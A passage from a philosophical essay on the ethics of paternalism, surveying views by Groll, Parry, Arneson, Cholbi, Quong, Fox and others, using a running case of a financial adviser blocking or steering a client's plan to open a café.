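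Suppose neither man gets the tube, and the reason given in both cases is that he doesn't want it. Groll thinks the two refusals play different roles. Carl's surrogate has to work out what is good for Carl, and his refusal is part of the answer, because forcing surgery on him could be traumatic and because shaping his own life may be good for him even in his condition. If his refusal outweighs everything else, Groll calls his will "substantially decisive". Bob's will is "structurally decisive", which means it works like an order from someone entitled to give it. The doctor should not weigh it at all, because it makes what is good for Bob irrelevant to what she may do.

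If Bob demands something of his doctor, she can sensibly tell him, "I know this will do you no good, but your demand gives me a reason to comply." Expert testimony is different, because an expert's saying something gives us no reason to believe it if we already know it is false. The right to decide about one's own good therefore does not reduce to the value of agency. Bob's good may well include running his own life, but a doctor could give that generous weight and still fail to see that his demand itself gives her a reason to comply.

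She could even wrong him while doing what he wants. If she weighs Bob's wish against the other things that are good for him, finds that it tips the balance, and tells him she has decided against surgery, Bob could reasonably protest that it was not her decision to make. Groll therefore proposes that A acts paternalistically towards B when A acts for B's good without treating B's will as structurally decisive. This case is missed by definitions that count an act as paternalistic only if it goes against the person's will.

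They also have trouble with cases where someone has not yet formed a will. Ernest is in debt, and his friend Sabina secretly pays it down. He would be very upset if he knew, but it has never occurred to him that anyone might do this, so she isn't acting against any decision of his. In a variation, Ernest desperately wants her to pay but hasn't yet asked, and she pays without considering what he wants. Groll thinks Sabina acts paternalistically in the original case, and at least shows a paternalistic attitude in the variation, where she does what he wants only by luck.

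But not every failure to obey is wrong. Surrogates act paternalistically, in Groll's sense, towards patients like Carl, and they should. Groll also describes two company owners who ban trans fats from the staff cafeteria. Eleanor does so purely for her employees' health, after a survey in which they unanimously opposed the idea. Zella does so after her employees petition for the ban and persuade her that it would be good for them. Neither owner treats the employees' will as an order, but Groll thinks only Eleanor does wrong. In 2012 he therefore favoured the view that the wrong lies in Eleanor's belief that her employees would judge badly. This is close to the view of Quong, Shiffrin and Cholbi that paternalism is insulting. He admitted that he had not explained why acting on such a belief would be wrong if it were well founded.

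Groll (2018), in *Paternalism and Rights*, argues that competent people have a right that no one else act solely or overridingly for their good without authorisation. Suppose Fatima's doctors have warned her that she may lose her hearing within a year if she goes to loud concerts. If her friend Rob hides her car keys on the night of a concert, he violates her property rights. Now suppose she has no car and would take Rob's without permission, so he hides his own keys. Groll thinks Rob still wrongs her, even though she has no claim to the keys, because he acts for her good without due concern for whether she wants him to.

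Groll argues that this right does not condemn presents, surprise parties or donations to Oxfam, because people who do these things normally presume they have permission and would hesitate if they learned that the help was unwelcome. People in close relationships have broad permission to look after each other, and students allow a professor to structure a course partly for their benefit. Groll recognizes that this can look like inventing a permission wherever one is convenient. The test is whether the helper would stop on learning that they did not have permission, which Rob would not do.

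Groll only sketches where the right comes from. It might protect some important interest, or it might follow from rational adults' capacity to set their own ends. Sarah Conly, who defends coercing people for their own good, doubts that this right exists.

### A power over one's own good

In *Why paternalism is wrong (when it is wrong)* (2026), Jonathan Parry, a philosopher at the London School of Economics (LSE), bases people's right to decide about their own good on an analogy with property. According to LSE's 2026 summary, the paper's central idea is that competent people have a particular normative power, meaning an ability to change what others are permitted to do. For example, a surgeon may cut into a patient who consents to an operation but not into one who refuses. Parry thinks people can control the use of their good in a similar way. *Paternalism and Exclusion* (van Oosterum 2024)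 discusses an earlier manuscript in which Parry explains that using someone's good means justifying one's action by appealing to the fact that it would be good for her.

The argument can be set out as follows:

1. Competent people have a right to control how others may use their bodies and property.
2. They have a right with a similar structure to control how others may use their good.
3. When a competent person refuses a benefit, she exercises this right, and others may no longer justify what they do by that benefit.
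4. A paternalist justifies interfering with her by just such a benefit.
5. So the paternalist trespasses on something that is hers to control, and wrongs her even if she ends up better off.

Few people would dispute the first premise, and the fourth follows from what paternalism is. The argument therefore depends on the second and third, which depend on how far a person's good resembles her property.

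This right closely resembles ownership in some ways. A stranger who naps on someone's sofa while she is out, and leaves everything as it was, has wronged her without making her worse off. Nadia can likewise object to the block without claiming that it made her worse off, so the adviser doesn't answer that objection by pointing out that she gained. Owners can also lend what they own and ask for it back. When Nadia asks the adviser to decide about the café, she lends the adviser control over her good. This explains why the adviser may then act for her benefit and why she can normally change her mind.

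Nadia's good also differs from her bicycle. She cannot ride the bicycle while a neighbour has it, but any number of people can base their decisions on what is good for her at the same time. People also need permission to borrow a bicycle, but they don't need it to catch a stranger who trips. Others seem to be free to act for Nadia's good until she tells them not to, or at least until they have an easy chance to ask her.

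Van Oosterum's deeper objection is that a moral reason can be about Nadia, but it is mysterious how one could belong to her, as her bicycle does. He reports that Parry defends the power by the important values it serves, and replies that this does not show that people have the power, since many powers that nobody has would be useful. However, many philosophers defend property itself by the values it serves, without finding ownership mysterious. Property has laws and conventions behind it, though, whereas Parry's power would have to exist without them. The objection leaves the second premise in need of support but does not refute it.

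The power also has to explain cases like Rob's, in which a man asks a friend for money to spend on drugs and the friend refuses for the man's own good. People don't normally need a justification for keeping their own money, so ruling this one out would make little difference. Van Oosterum reports Parry's suggestion that his own view can be read negatively or positively. On the negative reading, a benefit the person has refused cannot justify anything. On the positive reading, using her good as a justification without her permission itself wrongs her, as trespass does. Only the positive reading explains why the man could complain about the refusal, so Parry seems to need it.

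### Small interferences and great harms

Arneson points out that any right protects some interest, and that infringements can affect that interest a great deal or hardly at all. Taking someone's spare shirt button infringes their right to property but hardly affects them. A seat-belt law and a theocracy that dictates nearly every choice in a person's life both infringe the right against paternalism, but the theocracy affects the person far more. Arneson thinks it would be fanaticism to insist on the right when the interference is slight enough and the harm it prevents is enormous.

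Feinberg usually responded to such examples by finding reasons for the law that were not paternalist. A law that makes walkers wear bright red in the woods during hunting season, for example, protects people who would otherwise dress without thinking of the danger, saves public hospitals money, and spares hunters the distress of shooting someone. Arneson then imagines a case where none of these reasons apply, because everyone knows the danger, walkers must buy insurance, and accidents don't distress hunters. He still finds the law sensible, and it is hard to see how wearing a red jacket could deprive walkers of anything more important than their lives.

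This objection works only against an absolute right. Someone who holds that the right is pro tanto can say that the law infringes it slightly and that the lives saved justify this. Arneson's case of Tom also works only against an absolute right. Tom is a healthy and competent young man who wants to end his life over a passing disappointment, such as someone else adopting the rabbit he had hoped for. He knows he would get over it. Feinberg's principles seem to imply that nobody may forcibly stop him, and Arneson thinks a theory that implies this has gone badly wrong.

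Some of Arneson's other arguments also bear on a pro tanto right. He compares a person to the trustee of her own life, with a duty not to waste it, though he accepts that the duty disappears in very grim circumstances. If he is right, nobody is sovereign over her life in quite the way Feinberg thought. But having a duty does not automatically entitle others to enforce it. Arneson himself would reserve coercion for people who egregiously fail to make anything worthwhile of their lives, and someone who opens a doomed café is far from failing that badly.

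Arneson also argues that the comparison with nations would protect more choices than Feinberg wanted. National sovereignty includes the right to make policy on the basis of delusions, so if people are like nations, their right should protect uninformed choices too. Feinberg wanted to protect only voluntary choices, so he needs another reason for drawing the line there. Finally, people differ in how well they choose, mostly through no fault of their own. Those who choose badly would gain most from sensible paternalism and already tend to have worse lives, so Arneson suspects that opposing it is an "ideology of the good choosers". This gives those who believe in the right a reason not to make it too hard to override, though it doesn't show that the right is unreal.

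### Whether a person's good can cease to count

An opponent of paternalism can hold that a person's right to decide stops her own good from counting at all as a reason to interfere, rather than merely outweighing it. Grill (2010), in *Anti-paternalism and Invalidation of Reasons*, calls this invalidation. On this view, the harm Nadia's plan would do to her could not support blocking it, but harm to other people still could. Invalidation therefore allows more interference than an absolute right that nothing can override, but the two have the same result when only the person herself is affected.

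Grill argues against it with several cases. In one, adapted from Mill's bridge, a calm, intelligent and well-informed woman wants to live but has slightly misjudged the bridge, and stopping her from crossing would almost certainly save her life. If her good doesn't count, nobody should stop her. Grill notes that one could replace the fall with financial ruin, which makes the case much like Nadia's. Feinberg could reply that choosing to cross is not choosing to fall, and that such a great risk requires a very high degree of voluntariness. Grill answers that a choice can meet any standard ordinary people are able to meet and still rest on a tiny mistake. If every relevant mistake made a choice involuntary, the right would protect very few choices.

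In another case, a performer is about to attempt, entirely voluntarily, a stunt that endangers both her and a passer-by. Suppose, for illustration, that respect for her liberty counts 10 against stopping her, while the danger to her counts 3 and the danger to the passer-by counts 8 in favour. Together the dangers come to 11, so someone should stop her. If her own good doesn't count, the total is only 8, and no one should stop her. Counting her good at half its weight gives 9.5, which is still too little. Grill finds this result especially odd because the performer might agree about how much her own safety matters and disagree only about the passer-by.

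Parry's theory has a better answer to this than Feinberg's. If the performer is happy for others to take her safety into account, she has not refused to let them use her good, so it still counts. If she has refused, it makes no difference that she agrees about how much her safety matters, just as agreeing that her car would be useful to a neighbour does not mean she has lent it.

Grill's remaining arguments concern the threshold of competence or voluntariness at which the right is supposed to begin. Young teenagers care about running their own lives, and can do so to some extent, yet almost everyone thinks adults may weigh a teenager's good against her liberty. Grill asks why the weighing should stop once she becomes a little more competent. A threshold also produces sudden jumps. If someone is trying to end his life and is just below the required level of voluntariness, stopping him is clearly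 right, but slightly more information could put him above it and make stopping him clearly wrong. A pro tanto right that begins at a threshold has the same problem, though the jump is smaller. Grill advises opponents of paternalism to let a person's good count less and less as her choice becomes more voluntary. A defender of the right could follow this advice by letting the right strengthen gradually.

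Van Oosterum raises a related problem for Groll and Parry, whose views he understands in terms of what Joseph Raz called exclusionary reasons, which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. In Raz's example, a banker named Ann has to decide on an investment when she is exhausted after a long day. Her exhaustion doesn't count for or against the investment, but it is a reason not to act on her assessment of it tonight. Van Oosterum takes Groll to mean that Nadia's will gives the adviser a reason not to act for the sake of her good, and Parry to mean that her refusal prevents her good from justifying anything.

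Both philosophers want paternalism to be pro tanto wrong, but van Oosterum argues that neither of their accounts allows this. Exclusionary reasons are not supposed to be weighed against the reasons they exclude. If Tom's good is excluded, it stays excluded however much of it is at stake, and nobody may stop him. If a large enough benefit can defeat the exclusion, then his good was being weighed all along, and the idea of exclusion adds nothing.

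A natural reply is that one can wrong a person and still do the right thing. Someone who breaks a promise to meet a friend in order to help a man hit by a car wrongs the friend, but should still help. Van Oosterum thinks Parry cannot say that stopping Tom is right in the same way. The injured man's need justifies breaking the promise because the promise never ruled it out as a reason. But only Tom's own good could justify stopping him, and his refusal rules that reason out.

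Parry has suggested to van Oosterum that perhaps a person can exclude only a certain amount or proportion of her good. Van Oosterum worries that any such limit would be arbitrary, but this worry seems hasty. A hiker caught in a blizzard may break into a stranger's cabin. Nobody can say exactly how cold it has to be, but this doesn't make people doubt that the owner may normally keep hikers out. If powers over property give way in emergencies, a power over one's own good could too. Parry would then have to accept that a person's good limits her power over it, which is untidy but not contradictory.

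Van Oosterum would rather weigh Nadia's good directly against her autonomy. The strength of each side depends on facts such as how much well-being is at stake, how significant the choice is to her, and perhaps how close she is to the person interfering. He thinks paternalism is wrong when someone acts on the weaker reason. This easily handles Tom's case, since a great deal is at stake and the choice is not very significant even to him. But it has trouble with the case of Bob's doctor, who weighs everything correctly and does as Bob wishes. She has acted on the stronger reason, so van Oosterum has no obvious way to explain Bob's complaint that the decision was never hers to make. Anyone who shares that complaint has some reason to believe that people have a right to decide about their own good, even if that right can sometimes be overridden.

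### Blocking and steering Nadia

Nadia is wrong about the café's prospects, so a follower of Feinberg would first ask whether her choice is voluntary enough. Losing one's savings is serious, but people recover from it, so the standard for voluntariness should be lower than for crossing a deadly bridge. The adviser might reasonably delay the transfer until Nadia has looked at the figures. If she understands them and still wants to go ahead, the adviser should sign.

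Groll and Parry would reach the same conclusion, and it holds even if the right is only pro tanto. The cases that challenge an absolute right involve a slight interference and either an enormous harm or a choice that hardly matters to the person making it. But the café matters to Nadia, the block defeats her whole plan, and neither her life nor her health is in danger. The adviser could still refuse for other reasons, such as discovering that the café's seller was trying to launder money through the bank.

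Steering is a harder case because Nadia doesn't refuse anything. She never learns that the adviser is working to change her mind, and she ends up wanting to keep her savings. In a Cambridge talk with the same title as his paper, Parry (2024) argued that others may not justify their actions by benefits we have rejected. Read strictly, this doesn't cover secret steering. LSE's summary describes the wrong more broadly, as trying to benefit people "without adequately consulting our will", which the adviser does. The broader version is more plausible, because otherwise people could get around the right by hiding what they were doing. Groll makes the same point about Bob, whose doctor could not avoid paternalism by operating before Bob knew he needed the tube.

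The adviser also can't justify the manipulation by pointing out that Nadia dropped the plan herself. Feinberg held that subtle manipulation makes a choice less voluntary, so Nadia's change of mind is a poor exercise of her sovereignty. Her new wish resembles Ernest's, which Sabina satisfies by luck, except that the adviser deliberately produced the wish as well as satisfying it.

The difficult part is deciding what Nadia has authorised. By consulting an adviser, she accepts that the adviser will select and arrange information partly for her benefit, as students accept that a professor will choose the reading. But she asked for help making a decision, and an adviser who hides figures from her uses that request to make the decision for her.

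## Whether overriding people insults their competence

An adviser who hides figures from Nadia takes over a decision that was hers, and also acts on a low opinion of her. If she found out, she might mind the opinion more than the loss of the café. Several philosophers think this reaction points to what is wrong with paternalism. Applied to the adviser who refuses to sign, their argument is:

1. The adviser refuses because of a belief that Nadia can't look after her own good well enough in this matter.
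2. Acting on such a belief, when the decision belongs to a competent adult, treats her as less than an equal.
3. Treating a competent adult as less than an equal is pro tanto wrong.
4. So the refusal is pro tanto wrong, even if it leaves Nadia better off.

Competence here means the ability to understand, weigh and carry out a decision well enough for it to count as one's own. Competent people still make bad decisions, and Nadia is about to make one. Groll and Parry think the adviser wrongs her by disregarding her authority. The argument that overriding her insults her competence also depends on the adviser's opinion of her. If the adviser refused to sign because signing would end a yearly fee, Nadia could complain of greed, but not of this insult.

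### Three accounts of the insult

Seana Shiffrin gave an influential version of the argument in 2000. Her definition of paternalism, quoted in Fox (2019), *What's Special About the Insult of Paternalism?*, has four conditions. The paternalist aims to affect another person or that person's legitimate sphere of control. She substitutes her judgement or action for the other person's. The matter concerns the other person's interests or is otherwise that person's to control. She does this because she thinks her judgement or agency is likely to be better in some respect.

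None of these conditions requires the paternalist to act for the other person's benefit. In one of Shiffrin's examples, a man at a philosophy conference is mangling an important question, so a colleague cuts in and asks it clearly. Shiffrin counts this as paternalism even if the colleague only wants to hear the answer. Fox agrees that the colleague insults the man but finds it odd to call her a paternalist.

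In *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), Jonathan Quong restores the aim of benefiting someone to the definition of paternalism. His paternalist tries to improve a person's welfare, interests or values because he doubts her ability to manage the matter well, even with the relevant information. To explain what is wrong with this, Quong draws on John Rawls, who held that citizens count as free and equal partly because they can form, revise and pursue a conception of a good life. A paternalist treats an adult as if she lacked this ability, at least for the moment, and Quong thinks this demeans her moral status. Often the paternalist also implies that he has the ability himself and so ranks above her.

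*What is wrong with anti-paternalism?* (Sládeček, 2024) sets out Quong's reasons for not settling for older objections to paternalism. People aren't always the best judges of their own good. An objection based on the value of autonomy would allow paternalism that protects a person's future autonomy. It also relies on an ideal that some reasonable people reject, such as monks who prefer to live under a monastery's rules. Those monks could still object to someone treating them as inferiors.

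In *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, Cholbi (2016) builds on both accounts and asks which part of a person's agency the paternalist takes over. He distinguishes three powers people use to make and carry out choices. In his main example, a recovered alcoholic wants to keep her adult son from drinking and could interfere with any of the three. An adviser could do much the same to Nadia.

| Power | What the mother could do | What an adviser could do |
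|---|---|---|
| Recognition: seeing an option as worth considering | Keep her son ignorant of alcohol's appeal by avoiding restaurants that serve it, changing the channel during advertisements, and keeping him from making friends who drink | Keep Nadia from ever thinking of opening a business |
| Discrimination: choosing among the options one sees | Exaggerate the dangers of drinking | Hide the encouraging figures |
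| Satisfaction: carrying out what one has chosen | After he decides not to drink, hide the fact that a hard-drinking friend has invited him out | After Nadia decides to keep her savings, hide the fact that a cheap lease has come up |

Cholbi has the mother deceive her son in all three cases so that none of them seems worse merely because it involves force. He thinks keeping the son ignorant of alcohol's appeal is the worst, exaggerating the dangers is less bad, and hiding the invitation is the least bad. One reason is that each power depends on the one before it. The son can choose only among options he recognises, and his choice determines what he has to carry out, so someone who controls his options takes over more of what makes him the particular person he is. The other reason is that the deceptions show different degrees of distrust. A mother who hides the invitation trusts her son to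 decide whether to drink and doubts only that he will stick to his decision, while one who keeps him ignorant of alcohol's appeal doesn't trust him even to think about drinking.

The ranking affects how much good an interference must do to be justified. Suppose, for illustration, that hiding the invitation requires a benefit of 5, exaggerating the dangers requires 10, and censorship requires 20. A benefit of 12 would then justify hiding the invitation or exaggerating the dangers, but not censorship. Even so, Cholbi thinks the mother should interfere with the least central power that will achieve her aim. This holds even if she privately doesn't trust her son with anything, because Cholbi cares about the distrust her act shows, which may be less than she feels. He also compares only interferences that affect the same end. Stopping a woman from attending her church is worse than stopping her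 from buying her favourite pasta, though both interfere with carrying out a choice.

The adviser's refusal to sign is harder to place in this ranking, because its place depends on why Nadia wants the café. The refusal prevents her from carrying out her choice. Cholbi treats this kind of interference, with satisfaction, as minor because the paternalist shares the person's goal, as the mother does once her son has decided not to drink. The adviser shares Nadia's goal if she wants the café to pay for her retirement, so refusing to sign would seem less insulting than hiding the figures, which distorts the choice itself. If she wants to run a café for its own sake, the refusal overrules her goal. Cholbi says that overriding an end someone has rationally chosen interferes with discrimination, so in that case refusing to sign would be about as bad as hiding the figures.

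### What the paternalist has to believe

Fox points out that believing someone has shortcomings doesn't by itself move anyone to act. A sailor may believe that the earth is round, but this affects his course only if he wants to get somewhere. Likewise, the adviser must want something as well as doubt Nadia's judgement, and Fox thinks a paternalist must want the person's good for that person's sake. This is a fair correction to the definitions, but the argument still holds. The adviser would sign if Nadia's judgement seemed sound, so the low opinion of it is part of the reason for refusing.

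People can interfere for someone's benefit without having a low opinion of them. Someone who pulls a stranger back from a damaged bridge may think only that the stranger hasn't heard about the damage. Quong's definition leaves this case out, since it assumes that the person already has the relevant information. Sládeček describes a government that builds a road to a remote and beautiful landscape, hoping that people will come to appreciate it. The officials can do this without doubting anyone's judgement, since they need only believe that the place is hard to reach.

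Seat-belt laws are a harder case for Quong because most people do call them paternalist. Sládeček thinks they neither insult drivers nor question their deepest values. A legislator might vote for one because she forgets her own belt, without claiming to be superior to other drivers. Cholbi reports that Quong defines paternalism by a negative judgement rather than a comparison, partly because a person can doubt someone else's willpower without thinking his own is stronger. Still, if the legislator thinks that nearly everyone is careless about seat belts, herself included, it is hard to see whose status she has lowered. Sládeček suggests that Quong could treat the law as a general safety measure that citizens would adopt for themselves. The law would then insult no one, but Quong would have to deny that it is paternalist.

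Nicolas Cornell goes further, arguing that an act can be paternalist even if the person doing it has no such belief. In his example, which Fox recounts, a park ranger protects rare lichens by putting up a sign that forbids climbing on certain rocks. Climbers might reasonably take the sign to mean that the authorities know better than climbers what is safe. Cornell thinks paternalism is wrong to the extent that it expresses something insulting, whatever the person intended. Fox objects that this makes any action paternalist if people can reasonably misread it. The ranger could also remove the offence by adding a line about lichens, which suggests that the climbers misunderstood the sign and that nobody insulted them.

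The competence argument therefore applies to fewer cases than most people would call paternalistic. It does apply to Nadia's adviser, who has shown her the figures, thinks she is still judging them badly, and refuses to sign for that reason.

### Whether a well-supported belief can insult anyone

The adviser is also right about the café. Fox reports David Enoch's objection that nobody is morally entitled to other people's good opinion, because people should base their beliefs on evidence. If the evidence indicates that Nadia is a poor judge of business plans, the adviser does nothing wrong by believing it.

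Fox supports this with Stephen Darwall's distinction between two kinds of respect. We owe people recognition respect because of a status they have, such as being a moral agent, while we give them appraisal respect for how good they are at something. Someone who denies that Serena Williams is a great tennis player is mistaken, but he hasn't wronged her. Likewise, the adviser with a low opinion of Nadia's business sense withholds only appraisal respect. Her equal status can't depend on judging as well as other people do, since people's judgement varies widely and nobody thinks their moral status varies with it.

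Defenders of the argument can grant all this and say that the insult lies in acting on the belief. In an example from *Identity Threat*, Tina judges that she is better than Ursula at choosing where Ursula should study, so she tips the decision. Ursula might well agree that Tina knows more about education, but she is unlikely to agree that this entitles Tina to guide choices that mainly concern Ursula. *What Relational Egalitarians Should (Not) Believe* similarly separates belief from treatment in the theory of justice. Some philosophers hold that justice requires people to relate as equals, and that this means both regarding and treating one another as equals. The paper argues that these philosophers should drop the requirement that people regard one another as equals.

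But people often act on low opinions of each other's abilities without insulting anyone. An orchestra that turns down a weak violinist acts on a judgement about her playing, and she has no complaint if the judgement is fair. Nadia's case differs because the savings are hers to spend, whereas the orchestra was choosing its own members.

Cholbi tries to explain why the adviser should not act on the belief even if it is well supported. He argues that respecting someone's agency means not crossing a boundary, and that people are owed this respect even when they reason badly. He draws on Ian Carter's idea that respect involves not looking behind the exterior that people present as moral agents. On this view, we need to know that someone has the minimum capacities of an agent, but beyond that we should not let differences in ability affect how we treat her. Cholbi compares this to how judges must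 set aside hearsay. If someone falls below the minimum, respect gives way to protecting or restoring her agency, though he admits that it can be hard to tell who falls below it. For example, if the alcoholic's son were already addicted, his mother would have to ask how much of his rational agency remained.

The comparison with judges shows that people can have a duty to set aside relevant evidence. But courts exclude hearsay to keep trials fair, which doesn't explain why the adviser should set aside evidence about Nadia. Assessing her judgement is part of the adviser's job. Cholbi's best answer is that when we refrain from paternalism, we treat a person's will as authoritative simply because it is hers. On this view, the adviser may assess Nadia's reasoning as harshly as the evidence warrants and tell her so, but may not use that assessment to take the decision away from her.

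Sarah Conly defends paternalistic laws against the charge of disrespect in *Against Autonomy* (2013). She cites research indicating that people make predictable errors in reasoning, and would use the law to make them do what they would want to do if fully informed and fully rational. She doubts that letting people hurt themselves irreparably is as respectful as those who allow it suppose.

Fahmy, in *Kantian Perspectives*, replies that people's claim to respect never depended on their being fully rational. According to Immanuel Kant, human beings have dignity because they are capable of morality, and this gives competent adults the authority to choose their own ends and the means to them. Evidence that they choose means badly therefore doesn't weaken their claim to respect. Fahmy thinks a paternalist treats a person merely as a means to that person's own welfare. She draws on a test from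 Samuel Kerstein, which says that one way to use someone merely as a means is to do something to her without her agreement when it is reasonable to believe that she would refuse if she knew about it.

This is a good answer to Conly, but it gives up much of the original argument. Fahmy says outright that her core objection isn't that paternalists fail to respect people's rational capacities. Someone who thought Nadia was a brilliant judge of cafés and secretly moved her money anyway would fail Kerstein's test just as badly.

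### Whether the insult depends on the right to decide

If the adviser insults Nadia only because the decision was hers, the competence argument may add little to the argument from rights. Fox gives the example of a burglar who steals his television. The burglar dismisses the idea that Fox is a moral agent with rights, which is insulting even if Fox is too frightened to notice. Fox concludes that paternalists insult people in the same way burglars do, by withholding recognition respect, and that the main reason to worry about paternalists is that they intrude on people's autonomy. Cholbi partly agrees. He thinks the intrusion is fundamental and that paternalists insult people because they intrude on them.

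Shiffrin's defenders can point to cases of disrespect where no ordinary right seems to be at stake, including one that Fox himself describes. Angus is trying to give up smoking, and his brother Malcolm expects him to fail, especially in the first week. So Malcolm visits the local shops early every morning and buys all the cartons of Angus's favourite brand. He violates none of Angus's ordinary rights or liberties, yet he treats Angus like a child. Groll could say that Malcolm violates a right against unauthorised help, but Groll introduced that right partly to deal with similar cases, so it doesn't independently explain them.

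The insult also helps explain why some intrusions are worse than others. Suppose two advisers refuse to sign, with the same results, but one thinks Nadia has made an understandable mistake and the other thinks she is a fool. Both have infringed the same right to the same extent, but she seems to have a stronger complaint against the second.

Fox accepts that motives matter, but thinks that acting out of care makes the paternalist's insult milder, because it implies that the person is worth helping for her own sake. Care can also partly excuse a mistake, as when a father rushes to help a child who has become more independent than he realises. A burglar who gives the proceeds to the poor may have a partial excuse too, but he hasn't softened the insult to his victim, because he wasn't acting for the victim's sake. People are often more hurt by paternalism from a friend than from a stranger.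 Fox's explanation is that a friend's disrespect threatens a relationship they value as well as their standing.

If care softens the insult, paternalism might be less wrong between friends. Quong thinks it is at least easier to justify. A friend who pays someone to visit a nature reserve, hoping she will learn to love it, can draw on detailed knowledge of her, while a government that subsidises such visits treats everyone alike. Bengtson and Midtgaard argue in *Paternalism Is Not Less Wrong in Intimate Relationships* that neither beneficence nor better knowledge supports the view that paternalism is less wrong between intimates. Better knowledge makes a friend more likely to be right about what would help. But the competence argument applies even when the paternalist is right, so being right more often shouldn't reduce the insult.

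A paternalist sometimes thinks more highly of a person than that person thinks of herself. Suppose Nadia wants to give all her savings to a brother who bullies her, because she believes she deserves no better. An adviser who refuses to sign off on the gift is defending her equality when she doesn't see herself as an equal. In *Self-Respect Paternalism*, Midtgaard argues that paternalism directed at a lack of self-respect is not, all things considered, insulting. The adviser still doubts Nadia's judgement, so the refusal may be somewhat insulting. But it is hard to say that the adviser treats her as an inferior, and if the refusal still wrongs her, that seems better explained by her right to decide than by any insult.

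### Future selves and the ranking of wrongs

Quong treats the ability to pursue a good life as a threshold that people either reach or don't. According to Sládeček, David Birks objects that this leaves Quong unable to distinguish mild interferences from serious ones. Birks imagines stopping someone from counting blades of grass all day, and stopping someone from taking pills that improve his counting but could kill him. Most people would object much more to the first, but Quong's view seems to imply that both are equally wrong. Quong could reply that both are equally insulting, but only the second prevents enough harm to outweigh the insult.

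Cholbi's ranking is more ambitious, and van Oosterum challenges it in *Future Selves, Paternalism, and Our Rational Powers*, starting from Derek Parfit's work on personal identity. Parfit thought that psychological continuity, such as shared memories and intentions, justifies a person's special concern for her own future, and that this continuity comes in degrees. If someone's future self will be only weakly connected to her, harming that self is somewhat like harming another person. Parfit concluded that it could be wrong to let people do to their future selves what it would be wrong for them to do to others.

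Suppose the alcoholic's son takes up drinking and fifty years later has liver failure, depression and cognitive problems. If his mother could have protected an unrelated person from these problems by censoring alcohol, few would object. Van Oosterum argues that protecting the old man her son will become isn't clearly different. If so, the censorship wouldn't be wrong, even though it interferes with recognition, which Cholbi considers the worst kind of interference.

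One might reply that a person owns all his future selves and may shape them as he likes. Van Oosterum answers that every choice is made by a self at a particular time, and that it would be unfair to put the young man's plans before the old man's. One might also reply that if the old man is practically someone else, the mother is preventing harm to others and isn't acting paternalistically. Van Oosterum responds that she can act both to prevent harm to others and for her son's own good, and that the second reason is enough to make her act paternalist.

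However, the example doesn't contradict Cholbi's ranking. He says only that censorship needs a stronger justification than exaggeration or hiding an invitation, and the prospect of such a miserable old age may provide one. Preventing that misery would also justify the milder deceptions, so if they would keep the son from drinking, the mother should still prefer them.

Van Oosterum's other example tests the ranking more directly. A Jehovah's Witness refuses a blood transfusion that isn't needed to save her life. A hypnotist could block her thoughts about transfusions, which interferes with recognition, or paralyse her so that she can't escape, which interferes with satisfaction. The transfusion goes ahead either way, and van Oosterum finds paralysis more repellent. Cholbi might answer that paralysis is also a horrifying use of force. He says that tying someone to a chair to keep her from a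 dessert may be worse overall than lying about how it tastes, though the lie is the worse act of paternalism. Van Oosterum thinks one could change the details to remove the horror. But nobody has a reliable way to separate the paternalist part of a wrong from the rest, so readers' reactions to such cases are only weak evidence for or against the ranking.

Van Oosterum suggests a repair that uses modifiers, which are facts that make a reason stronger or weaker without being reasons themselves. A discount on coffee strengthens a coffee drinker's reason to visit a café but gives no reason to someone who hates coffee. Similarly, interfering with recognition could strengthen the reason against paternalism, a great difference between present and future selves could weaken it, and the importance of the choice to the person could strengthen it again. This is flexible enough to fit the examples, but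 we can no longer tell how wrong an interference is from the power it affects. The difference between selves matters little in Nadia's case. She may be poorer and more tired in five years, but she will remember the café and probably still care about many of the same things.

### Someone who admits to a weak will

Angus might agree with everything Malcolm believes about him. He wants to stop smoking, knows that he gives in when he sees his favourite brand, and has tried and failed before. If the insult were only Malcolm's low opinion of his willpower, it would be strange for Angus to resent it, since he shares that opinion.

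This is a mild case on Cholbi's ranking, because Malcolm accepts his brother's goal and doubts only his brother's ability to achieve it. Fahmy discusses a similar case, in which a woman hides, steals and destroys her friend's cigarettes because she knows he wants to quit. If she had offered to do this and he had accepted, she would have neither acted paternalistically nor used him merely as a means. Fahmy thinks the most likely reason the woman hasn't asked is that he would object and stop leaving his cigarettes where she could find them.

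So the friend can admit that his will is weak and still complain that she didn't ask him. He might prefer nicotine patches, or want to find out whether he can quit alone. Admitting a weakness doesn't give other people permission to act on it. If Nadia tells her adviser that she always gets carried away by new projects, the adviser can offer to refuse her next request for a transfer, but refusing without making that offer would be acting without her permission.

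Fahmy also thinks that people develop judgement and self-command by making their own mistakes, and that in Kant's view this moral development matters more than happiness. Conly replies that the lesson may come too late, since someone with lung cancer gains little from learning that she misjudged the risk. Fahmy accepts that the harm can be great but thinks it may be worth it if the person becomes morally better. That will persuade few people who don't already rank virtue above welfare, as Kant did. The complaint about not asking people doesn't depend on that ranking, and it applies even to a smoker who would learn nothing from another failure.

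### Open argument that shows distrust

The adviser who argues openly with Nadia works through her own reasoning. Cholbi explains that argument usually avoids the charge of paternalism because giving someone reasons in the sincere hope of persuading her shows at least some confidence that she can respond to them. But Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that giving reasons can itself be paternalist when it stems from distrust of a person's agency, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on her sphere of agency.

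Suppose Nadia says she wants to think about the café over the weekend. That evening the adviser emails her forty pages on failed restaurants, then calls twice on Saturday and insists on an answer by Sunday night. Everything in the forty pages is true and relevant, but Nadia has no time to decide for herself how much each fact matters. She may reasonably conclude that the adviser doesn't believe she could work it out alone. Cholbi, drawing on Tsai, describes a similar case in which someone is flooded with reasons and subtly pressed for a quick decision. He thinks respect requires letting people engage with reasons on their own terms.

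If distrust alone were insulting, most unrequested advice would be too. Anyone who warns a friend about a contract thinks the friend may have missed something. Tsai's other conditions help separate advice from insult, because a brief warning need not convey a lack of confidence in the friend's judgement or intrude on the decision. But whether it does either depends on its tone and timing, and people will judge these differently.

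*Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* (2017) agrees with Tsai that rational persuasion can be objectionably paternalist but disagrees about why. It interprets Tsai as saying that such persuasion undermines the value of the person's life, and argues instead that it is wrong because it goes against her will. The difference matters if Nadia enjoys a fierce argument and has told the adviser to hold nothing back. Forty pages and two phone calls would then be what she asked for, even if the adviser privately thought she could never have reached the right answer without them. If she had asked for a quiet weekend, even one friendly call could go against her will.

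## Whether overriding people devalues their interests

An adviser could wrong Nadia even while thinking she has excellent judgment about cafés. Suppose the adviser expects her café to thrive but refuses to sign because the adviser earns a yearly fee on her savings. Her complaint would be that the adviser put the fee ahead of her interests.

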